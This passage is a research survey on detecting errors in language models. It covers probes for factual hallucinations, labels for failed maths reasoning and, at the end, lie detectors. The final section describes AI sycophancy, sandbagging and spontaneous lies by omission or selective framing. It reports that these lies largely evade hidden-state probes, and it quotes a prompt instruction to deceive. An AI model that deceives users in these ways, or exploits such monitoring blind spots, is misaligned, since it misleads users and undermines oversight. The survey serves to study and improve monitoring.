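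The threshold is the average divergence over the model's correct answers. An error above it counts as associated and an error below it as unassociated. Many correct answers also fall below the threshold, so an "unassociated" error can still depend on the name about as much as they do.

Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. (The birthplace example illustrates the idea but isn't in the data.) The model produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of the errors were associated. Mistral-7B produced similar counts.

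### A blind spot that rarity doesn't explain

For each type of error, Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of that type, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tested some signals that don't require hidden states. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
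| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe that scored 0.69 was trained on equal numbers of associated errors and correct answers, with no other errors included, so rarity can't explain the result. Labelling errors by cause doesn't solve the problem either, because this probe already had those labels. In the two-type example, using a separate probe for each type caught two-thirds of both types. But associated errors are closer to the variant in which B failures coincide with the successes, though here they overlap only partly.

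At the same high threshold, the last-token probe for unassociated errors caught 84% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers, while the probe for associated errors caught 43% and wrongly flagged 23%. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for errors and correct answers, an AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a recall of about 5% at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to about 41%.

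A linear probe with 4,096 weights and 2,000 training examples can miss a weak signal, so a better probe might score above 0.69 on the same hidden states. But the probe for unassociated errors had the same amount of training data.

Labeling errors by cause did help with the easier type, unassociated errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of both types, its AUROC on unassociated errors was about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for a probe dedicated to that type. They attribute the drop to the associated errors in the training set. Part of the drop could also come from having fewer unassociated errors to learn from, since the mixed set still contained 1,000 errors in total.

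Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong, had the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions of one error type and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right.

| Refusal rate on new questions | Trained on unassociated errors | Trained on associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 23.5% |
| Associated errors | 28% | 33% |

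The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse a question that had led to an associated error than one it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for associated errors by only five percentage points.

Associated errors may be more common in actual use than their 16% share suggests, because users presumably ask more about well-known people. For the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 29% of the errors. For the people with the fewest page views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

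The page-view result also weakens the case that the probes detect error itself. Page views alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors, without any information about the answer. A probe could come close to 0.93 by recognising obscure people, much as monitors for coding agents can score well by recognising hard tasks.

### How much the labels build in

Cheang and colleagues used attention to define the two types of error, so some of the differences they later found were bound to appear. For example, they found that attention carries much more information from the name to the last token in associated errors than in unassociated ones, which they acknowledge is expected given the labels.

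Two further tests corrupted the model's hidden states, one at the name and the other at the last token. Both changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors. The test at the name partly overlaps with the attention-blocking test, because information about the person has to travel through attention to reach the answer. If blocking attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the name shouldn't change it much either. The test at the last token avoids most of this problem. Associated errors also group with correct answers when compared by page views. This is better evidence than either test because page views come from outside the model.

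The labels also guarantee part of the gap in detection, because they sort errors by how much they resemble correct answers in one respect. But they don't determine whether the hidden states contain another sign of truth that could separate associated errors from correct answers. The probe could use any such sign but detected only a weak one, so the 0.69 is more informative than the difference between 0.69 and 0.93.

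Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar result without attention-based labels. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on some of the biographies. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. Some detection methods worked well at $\rho = 0$, but performance, including that of linear probes, fell sharply as $\rho$ approached 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high $\rho$, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

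This experiment also shows that an error about an unknown person can still come from an association. If most people with a certain surname come from one city, the name alone provides an association with that city.

Wang and colleagues then tested newer models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector they tested got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance when it was highest. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 became more confident and more consistent as the overlap increased, even when they were wrong. This evidence is correlational, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways, but it extends the finding beyond two small models.

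The refusal results and the tests of internal processing cover only LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four kinds of question with very short answers. Long answers and extended reasoning give a model more chances to make mistakes and to correct them.

### Ignorance, rephrasing and repetition

The older division between ignorance and error despite knowledge depends on how researchers test for knowledge. In their 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues counted a question as known if a model gave six correct answers out of six and as unknown if it gave none, and they excluded the rest. When they then changed the prompt, as in the Greenland example, the models gave wrong answers to 4–24% of the known questions, depending on the model, prompt and dataset.

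Missing knowledge may now explain few of the errors that large models make about facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

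A simpler test is to rephrase the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the original error as vanishing under rephrasing. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they classed it as persistent. About ten wordings were enough for fairly stable labels. More wordings can only move an error from persistent to vanishing, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper bound.

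About 62% of errors vanished and 36% persisted. Seven methods based on uncertainty missed similar shares of each type (36% of vanishing errors and 34% of persistent ones), but they corrected 30% of the vanishing errors they detected and only 4% of the persistent ones. Some gap in correction is unsurprising, because persistent errors are by definition those that many changes have already failed to fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original wording, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't rephrase anything. The result is therefore not purely circular, though a question that a model gets wrong in 30 wordings is likely to be hard for any method.

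Inviting the model to admit uncertainty reduced persistent errors from 36% to 4% of all errors, because most of them became admissions of uncertainty. The methods then missed half of the persistent errors that remained.

Wrong answers also differ in whether the model repeats them when asked the same question again. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers per question from four models. Detectors that look for disagreement among answers had AUROCs of 0.80–0.96 on errors that varied and 0.34–0.55 on errors that repeated. Darshan and colleagues point out that this is nearly circular, since disagreement defines the two types, so they kept the labels and tried other signals. The gap in AUROC shrank to 0.13–0.29 when they compared the wording of whole responses. For LLaDA, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, they also used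 signals from a single answer and still found a gap of about 0.1, which can't come from comparing answers.

These tests probably don't pick out the same cases. The table shows the label each test would probably assign to three hypothetical errors.

| Error | Blocking attention | Knowledge test | Rephrasing | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says Obama was born in Chicago, but usually answers Honolulu | Associated | Despite knowledge | Vanishes | Could repeat or vary |
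| Names a celebrity's famous uncle as the father, and has never learned the father's name | Associated | Ignorance | Persists | Repeats |
| Invents a father for an obscure person | Unassociated | Ignorance | Persists | Varies |

The published figures also suggest that the studies' categories of error do not match. Unassociated errors made up 84% of errors for LLaMA-3-8B, while persistent errors made up 36% in the rephrasing study, though this comparison is rough because the questions and models differed. Facts that models store but fail to recall are disproportionately about obscure subjects, whereas associated errors are most common for famous people.

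The tests for knowledge and for rephrasing set very different standards, even though they seem the most alike. A typical question whose error disappeared under rephrasing got a correct answer in only 13–17% of the wordings. At that rate, the model would almost never answer correctly six times out of six, so Simhi and colleagues would not count the answer as known. A single correct answer could also be a lucky guess.

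The type of error also depends on the model. Among 347 questions that both LLaDA and another model, Dream, got wrong, 181 had a repeated error in LLaDA but a varying one in Dream, and only 17 had the reverse. Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between models in which questions they got wrong despite knowing the answer. They also found that a probe trained on a model's own errors detected those errors better than one trained on generic wrong answers. A developer who labels errors by cause would therefore have to repeat the work for each new model.

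### Changing the input instead of the label

If hidden states barely separate an associated error from a correct answer, a monitor needs other information. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, get this information by removing words from the question. In one example, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the act All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model picks him anyway, perhaps because it associates the record label more strongly with him.

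Their method neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how the model's preference between the two candidate answers changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the measurements on the remaining ones. Removing the misleading keyword after an error often shifts the model's preference to the correct answer, whereas removing the supporting keyword after a correct answer tends to leave the model with no clear preference. A classifier learns to distinguish these two patterns.

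This classifier had an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists where a separate test had shown that Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts. A standard hidden-state probe scored 0.671 and the best hidden-state method scored 0.730. The classifier was trained only on answers labeled correct or incorrect, with no labels for the cause of an error, so the improvement came from a better input. It also scored 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings without retraining.

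The method only works with two candidate answers to compare. For open-ended questions, someone has to supply the alternative, and Tong and colleagues used a language model to do this on two of their benchmarks. Testing every keyword also takes many runs of the model per question, though they found versions that use less compute and work almost as well. Another option is to check the answer against a reference text. A fact-checking model with access to the scientists' full profiles scored 0.926 on the same questions.

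### Scores that depend on the benchmark

Some published probes score much higher. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, a widely used benchmark. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that a simple comparison of the answers' wording, with no access to the model, scores 0.98 on HaluEval. The benchmark supplies ready-made correct and false answers, and the false ones are worded differently, so a probe can score almost perfectly by detecting their style. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had a model write its own answers instead, the AUROC of one of their probes fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

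Hussain and Kantarcioglu found this kind of flaw in four of six benchmarks, but it doesn't explain every good result. On HaluBench, where they say no answer text appears in the prompt, two supervised probes scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the wording alone. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, the same probes did no better than chance. They state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include one at 0.78.

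Cheang and colleagues used the models' own answers instead of ready-made ones. Any probe's signal may still overlap with the confidence visible in the output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) studied probes that predict how badly a model will do at guessing the next token, rather than whether a statement is true. Controlling for the model's confidence removed 60% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined many output signals into one strong detector. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

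A small gain across all errors combined can hide a larger gain on one type. For LLaMA-3-8B, the last-token probe beat the answer's probability by 0.07 on unassociated errors and by 0.20 on associated ones. Hidden states may therefore be most useful for detecting the errors that the answer's probability misses, even though they detect those errors poorly.

The mix of errors in a benchmark also affects the score. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, argues that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, whoever the question is about. Given the error shares Cheang and colleagues measured, the same monitor would score 0.93 on a benchmark about the least-viewed people and 0.86 on one about the most-viewed.

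## Wrong answers to mathematics problems

A reasoning model can write thousands of words of working before it answers a mathematics problem. If the answer is wrong, the problem may be beyond the model, another attempt might succeed, or one step may have ruined an attempt that could have worked. An outcome label doesn't distinguish these cases. With a long written solution, unlike a short factual answer, researchers can restart the model from any point and see whether it can still succeed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses such restarts to label wrong attempts by type, then tests whether a probe trained only on outcome labels separates the types.

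The study used two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B). Each model made 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard problems, usually four per problem. The 4B model got 20% of its attempts wrong and the 8B model got 17% wrong.

### Three failure types from rollouts

Subhnil and colleagues split each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it continues from there:

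$$V_t = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{problem and steps } 1,\dots,t), \qquad \hat{p}_t = \frac{\text{correct rollouts}}{K}$$

They estimated $V_t$ by sampling $K$ rollouts from the partial solution and taking the share that reached the correct answer. $K$ was usually 8, but 16 when they retested a partial solution.

A low value doesn't always mean that the attempt is lost, because the model may later notice its mistake. They therefore define the best value still reachable as the highest value at the current step or any later step of the same attempt:

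$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

A wrong attempt is a capability gap if $V_t^*$ is at or below 0.1 before the model has written anything. It is a near miss if $V_t^*$ stays above 0.1 to the end. If $V_t^*$ starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through, the attempt is a pit, and the step where this happens is its decisive step.

Here is a wrong attempt with invented results for eight rollouts per partial solution. As in the study, the tested points are steps 0, 1 and 2, then every second step.

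| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts out of 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout rate | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best value still reachable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

All eight rollouts started after step 4 fail, but two started after step 6 succeed, so the model recovered from whatever went wrong. None started after step 8 or later succeed. The attempt is therefore a pit with its decisive step at 8, though the mistake could be in step 7, which nobody tested. If one rollout started after step 10 were correct, the last success rate would be 0.125 and the attempt would be a near miss. If no rollouts from any step were correct, it would be a capability gap.

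An older rule picks the first step with the lowest rate, which here is step 4. In the real data, the two rules chose the same step in only 15% of pits for the 4B model and 12.5% for the 8B model.

With a threshold of 0.1, one success in eight rollouts makes a partial solution recoverable, but one in 16 (0.0625) doesn't. Labels from so few rollouts are noisy. If 20% of continuations would succeed, eight independent rollouts all fail about 17% of the time. Taking a maximum also creates a bias in the other direction. If only 2% of continuations would succeed from each of ten partial solutions, at least one of the ten will show a success in eight rollouts about 80% of the time. Retesting with 16 rollouts reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so the labels probably place some decisive steps too late. Subhnil and colleagues also labelled some of the 4B attempts a second time with half as many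 rollouts. Of the 815 attempts labelled pits the second time, 76 had first been labelled capability gaps and eight had been labelled near misses.

A capability gap also depends on the length limit. The original attempts could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout had to finish within 4,096. If the model goes wrong while it is still more than 4,096 tokens from a solution, every rollout can fail, even on a problem the model could have solved with a longer limit.

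### What the outcome-trained probe misses

The main probe reads hidden states from two layers at every step and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Its training label is the outcome of the whole attempt, repeated at each step. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracks and where the answer appears, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that only a lead of 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller. However, adding the probe's score to the text classifier did raise the classifier's AUROC by about 0.04.

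A probe may partly be detecting the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in the reasoning add little information beyond question difficulty when answers to different questions are compared, but still help distinguish two answers to the same question.

The next table shows each failure type's share of wrong attempts and how often the probe missed it. A miss is a wrong attempt that the probe, at the final step, rates as at least 50% likely to be correct.

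| Failure type | Share, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Pit | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe is best at detecting the rarest type, so rarity can't explain this pattern. For the 8B model, recall on pits is 19%, slightly below the pooled recall of about 22%. Recall is low partly because of the cutoff. Since 83% of the 8B model's attempts are correct, a well-calibrated probe puts the chance of a correct answer below 50% only when there is strong evidence of an error.

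The difference between the types doesn't depend on the cutoff. For the 8B model, the probe gives a random pit a higher chance of being correct than a random near miss 76% of the time. This can mislead anyone using the probe to decide what to do next, because it tends to give higher scores to attempts that the model can no longer rescue by continuing.

Near misses and pits also differ in length, problem difficulty and where the answer appears. After Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for the best reachable value at the start, the gap in miss rates shrank from 35 to 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and from 22 to 4 for the 4B model. They had set 8 points as the minimum difference that would count, and only the 8B gap met it. The starting value alone explains very little of the gap, which was still 34–39 points among 8B attempts with similar starting values.

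One possible explanation is that the probe responds to signs of indecision. At the end of a near miss, the model could still give either a right or a wrong answer, but at the end of a pit it almost always gives a wrong one. Detectors that look for disagreement among answers miss repeated factual errors for a similar reason. Subhnil and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also didn't break down the text classifier's misses by type, so the pattern may not be specific to hidden states.

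Grading errors account for a small part of the misses. For instance, "true" was sometimes marked wrong because the answer key listed "yes", and a probe that was rightly confident in such an answer was counted as missing a failure. Correcting these labels lowered the 8B miss rate on pits only from 81.5% to 80%.

### What outcome labels can teach

Subhnil and colleagues prove a proposition about the best probe that training on outcomes could produce. Since cross-entropy loss is lowest when a score equals the true probability, the best score $g^*$ is the probability of a correct answer given the hidden states so far, $h$. That probability is also the average value of the partial solutions that produce those hidden states:

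$$g^*(h) = P(\text{correct} \mid h) = E[V_t \mid h]$$

In principle, then, a probe can learn the value of a partial solution from outcome labels, without rollouts, but only as far as that value can be determined from the hidden state. If half of the partial solutions that share a hidden state $h$ have a value of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the best score the probe can give them is 0.5. The proposition doesn't guarantee that a real probe, with limited data and a fixed design, gets close to this optimum.

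A single score also may not identify the failure type. A capability gap and a pit both end with a value of at most 0.1 and differ in what was possible earlier, so even a perfectly accurate score at the final step couldn't distinguish them. Perfectly accurate scores at every step would separate all three types once the attempt was over, because the definitions use only those values. But while the model is still writing, the best reachable value depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. A second proposition states that a probe can recover this value exactly only where the partial solution already determines it.

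Near misses and pits are the two types that the final value separates, since it is above 0.1 for a near miss and at or below 0.1 for a pit. If the outcome-trained probe estimated this value accurately, the chance that a random pit scores higher than a random near miss would be close to 0. The chance is instead 0.76 for the 8B model and 0.67 for the 4B model, so the probe scores the pit higher more often than not.

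A second probe read the same hidden states but was trained on rollout rates for wrong attempts and final labels for correct ones. It reversed the order of pits and near misses, with the chance that a random pit outscored a random near miss falling to 0.40 for the 8B model and 0.36 for the 4B model. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was about 0.025 lower than the first probe's.

The hidden states therefore contain some information about which attempts are still recoverable, but the outcome-trained probe did not use it in this way. Subhnil and colleagues think the rollout-rate labels produced the new order, but caution that the two probes also differ in how they combine information across steps, how they weight those steps and how long they trained. Training the first probe's design on the second probe's labels would help settle the question, but they didn't run that experiment.

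A third probe, trained on rollout rates from near misses and pits only, separated the two types with an AUROC of 0.91 on new problems. This suggests better labels can help a lot, although the probe was trained on almost the same quantity that the test measures, because the rollout rate at the end of an attempt also defines the two types. Nobody checked how well text features would separate them.

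Capability gaps and pits were harder to separate. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish them from one completed wrong attempt per problem. Its inputs are the activations of transcoders, which represent part of a network's computation as a much larger set of features, most of which are inactive at any one time.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
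| Transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Best method without hidden states | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Hidden states | 0.580 | 0.646 |

The lead over the best method without hidden states was 0.049 for the 4B model, just under the required 0.05, and 0.055 for the 8B model, just over it. Removing problems with doubtful labels raised the lead to 0.065 and 0.083. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.72 still misclassifies many capability gaps and pits at any cutoff, and this one works only on answers already known to be wrong.

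### Trying to find the decisive step

To repair a pit, it would help to know where the attempt became unrecoverable. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to read a finished attempt and point to the decisive step. They compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps, $L$:

$$t = \text{round}(f \times (L-1))$$

The rule's single number, $f$, was fitted on other problems. With $f = 0.75$, for example, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step attempt. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled step. The rule does fairly well because decisive steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

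| Probe's training labels | Model | Probe hits | Length rule hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive steps | 4B | 46% | 47% |
| Rollout rates | 4B | 36% | 48% |
| Final answers | 4B | 30% | 48% |
| Rollout rates | 8B | 43% | 50% |

The probe trained on decisive steps didn't beat the length rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five of these probes gave a lead of 2.6 percentage points under one training setting and no clear lead under another. The probe trained on rollout rates clearly beat the one trained on final answers in only one of five runs.

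These results don't show that the hidden states lack the information. Because of a processing error, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the attempts. The noisy rollout labels also limit how well any probe can score, and Subhnil and colleagues think this is the bigger problem. Averaging helped under one setting, so the individual probes had probably learned something beyond length. A search using stored rollout results from about seven points per attempt came within two steps of the labelled step in 80% of pits. But those results also defined the labels, so this figure isn't comparable with the probes' hit rates.

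### The first wrong step is a different target

Another way to improve on outcome labels is to label each step as valid or invalid, which is called process supervision. Training on final answers is called outcome supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two, and it used school-level word problems. Annotators marked the first step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution.

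A model trained with outcome supervision got 23.5% of final answers wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. The difference was larger in the reasoning behind correct answers, which contained a mistake in 19.8% of cases for the first model and 11.4% for the second. The reasoning figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions, on each kind of label. To their surprise, the models trained on outcomes gave scores that agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcomes. They warn that this may be specific to their dataset.

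Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose that half of a model's solutions are sound, and that 90% of the sound solutions and 30% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. If a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.6. Sound solutions average 0.3 more than that, and flawed ones 0.3 less. However, a quarter of the solutions labelled correct are flawed.

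Rollouts have the same flaw, because a rollout that reaches the right answer by a bad argument counts as a success. A problem the model can only guess at may therefore look recoverable.

Many developers use rollouts instead of human step labels and call a step correct if at least one continuation from it succeeds. *SCAN* (2025) points out that this measures the step's value, meaning what the model can still achieve from it, rather than whether the step is right. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and corrects itself two lines later, the step is invalid but its value may be high. A valid first step towards a long calculation that the model rarely finishes has a low value.

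*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels from rollouts matched human step labels 61–67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the continuations, and larger models were no better. When a judge model discarded successful rollouts that had explicitly corrected the step in question, agreement rose to 67–71%. The paper treats the discarded rollouts as noise, which makes sense for finding invalid steps, but they are valid evidence for deciding whether an attempt is still recoverable.

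Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on three sources of step labels and tested them in two ways. In the first test, the models had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The score was the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions and their accuracy on sound ones. In the second test, the models had to pick the best of eight solutions.

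| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step | Correct answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests, although the differences on the second test are small. A developer who looked only at final answers would choose the labels that are worst for finding mistakes. Their weakness is clearest on solutions that have a correct answer but a wrong step. On the three larger sets of these, a reward model trained on rollout labels found the wrong step 1–10% of the time, while one trained on human labels found it 28–50% of the time.

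The first invalid step and the decisive step can also be far apart. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to find where a small reasoning model's competition solutions first went wrong. More than 85% of these points were in the first 30% of the solution, whereas half of the decisive steps in the Qwen3 attempts came after the 70% mark. Models may often continue long after a mistake that they could still correct. But the two studies used different models and problems, and the bias in the rollout labels makes decisive steps appear later than they are, so the true gap may be smaller.

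Zhu and colleagues also restarted each failed solution from its last valid step, and at least one continuation succeeded for just over 20% of them. For most of the rest, removing the first mistake wasn't enough, at least with the number of continuations they sampled. A human-style step label would mark the same kind of mistake in both groups without showing which attempts the model could correct.

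### Which failed attempts can be rescued

The three failure types meet the definition of mechanistically different failures almost automatically, because rollouts sort attempts by what would repair them. Regenerating the ending has a fair chance of fixing a near miss but rarely fixes a pit, which needs a restart from before the decisive step. Neither repair helps much with a capability gap. Failures of the same type can still have different causes. For example, a pit might begin with a sign error or a misread condition.

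In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by which intervention works. They gave small reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and code, and collected 1,423 cases in which a model had failed at least once. Trying again was enough for 43% of these. For 37%, trying again failed at least half the time and another intervention did noticeably better. Nothing they tried fixed the remaining 20%. Their first group combines two of Subhnil and colleagues' types, near misses and pits, because trying again from the beginning can fix both.

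The other interventions change how the model chooses each token. One makes the choice more random at a single uncertain point. The rest mix the model's next-token scores with those of an earlier version, from before reasoning training, in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model scores a wrong token 1 point above the right one, and the earlier version scores the right token 3 points above the wrong one, the mixed scores put the right token ahead by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 points. Without mixing, the wrong token stays the most likely choice on every retry.

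Islah and colleagues then chose an intervention for each problem using three measures of the token probabilities in its failed attempts, without reading the text. Over all 1,423 cases, this succeeded 37% of the time, the same as trying again. It raised the success rate from 16% to 29% in the cases that needed another intervention, but lowered it by 7 percentage points in the other cases.

Part of that gain comes from how they defined the group. The group contains only cases where another intervention had beaten trying again, and their rule never chooses to try again. The gain therefore doesn't show that the three measures can recognise such cases in advance. For a developer who doesn't know which group a failure belongs to, the overall tie is more relevant.

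Failures that retries cannot fix may also need to be subdivided. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) sorts mathematics failures by whether the model lacked the ability to discover, the ability to execute, or both. Further training repaired 20–24% of the failures where only discovery was missing and 7–10% of those where both were missing, depending on the training method. Labels based only on repeated attempts might class both groups as capability gaps.

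In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose where to cut a failed solution so that the model could restart from there. During training, they cut each failed attempt at several places, let the model continue from each, and rewarded the cuts that led to correct answers. The only labels were final answers, but comparing cuts within one attempt showed where a restart helps. It may be possible to rescue a failed solution without finding its decisive step, since any cut that comes early enough can work.

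During use, a second small network flags attempts that are probably wrong. The system interrupts each flagged attempt once and adds a new user message asking for a concise solution. Across four models and six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Inserting an instruction into the model's own text instead of a new message had little effect.

Some of this gain may be unrelated to repairing a bad step. The system automatically treats an attempt without a final answer as a failure, and a request to be concise could help a model that had reached its length limit before answering. The outcome label also counts those attempts as wrong, even if every step was sound.

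## Lies told for different reasons

To label a statement a lie, researchers need evidence that it is false and that the model believes otherwise. An answer key can identify a wrong date or sum, but the error may be honest, like the birthplaces that models invent for obscure people. Researchers can't read a model's belief directly, so they usually infer it from a fact in the prompt or from the model's answer to a neutral version of the question.

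The label "lie" covers all falsehoods that meet this standard, but they can arise in different ways. In an instructed lie, the prompt tells the model to deceive. In a spontaneous lie, the model deceives without being told to, for instance when a company's assistant leaves out an embarrassing fact. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion even though it answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion. A sandbagging model denies an ability it has, or deliberately performs below it.

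In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors for two Llama models and scored instructed and spontaneous lies separately. Each prompt contained a user's question and an awkward fact, such as that a museum's prized vase is probably a counterfeit. Because the models don't readily lie on their own, the team often added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." A judge model compared each response with the facts in the prompt and labelled it truthful or deceptive. The team then trained a logistic probe to predict that label from the hidden state at the end of the response.

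The pooled AUROC was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B, but the detector flagged only 9% and 2% of the spontaneous lies. The last three rows of the table give the chance that a lie scores above the truthful response to the same prompt.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses in the test set | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Spontaneous lies among them | 271 (9%) | 122 (4%) |
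| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |
| Spontaneous lies, probe trained on the model's own responses | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Spontaneous lies, probe trained on ready-made responses | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Instructed lies, either probe | 0.90–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |

A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.95 and 0.98, close to the pooled scores. In ordinary use, hardly anyone tells a model to deceive them, so spontaneous lies, which make up 4–9% of the test set, would account for nearly all of the lies.

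The lies the probe misses are subtle, so Hollinsworth and colleagues don't treat this blind spot as strong evidence that the probe is broken. These lies mislead by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response. In one case, a refugee shelter received only 60% of its promised food because of budget constraints. The deceptive response states that the delivery was 40% short, but also claims that the programme is meeting 82% of its commitments. The truthful response also discloses the shortfall, but attributes it largely to a miscommunication with the vendor. The probe gave the deceptive response a lie probability of 0.16 and the truthful one 0.20.

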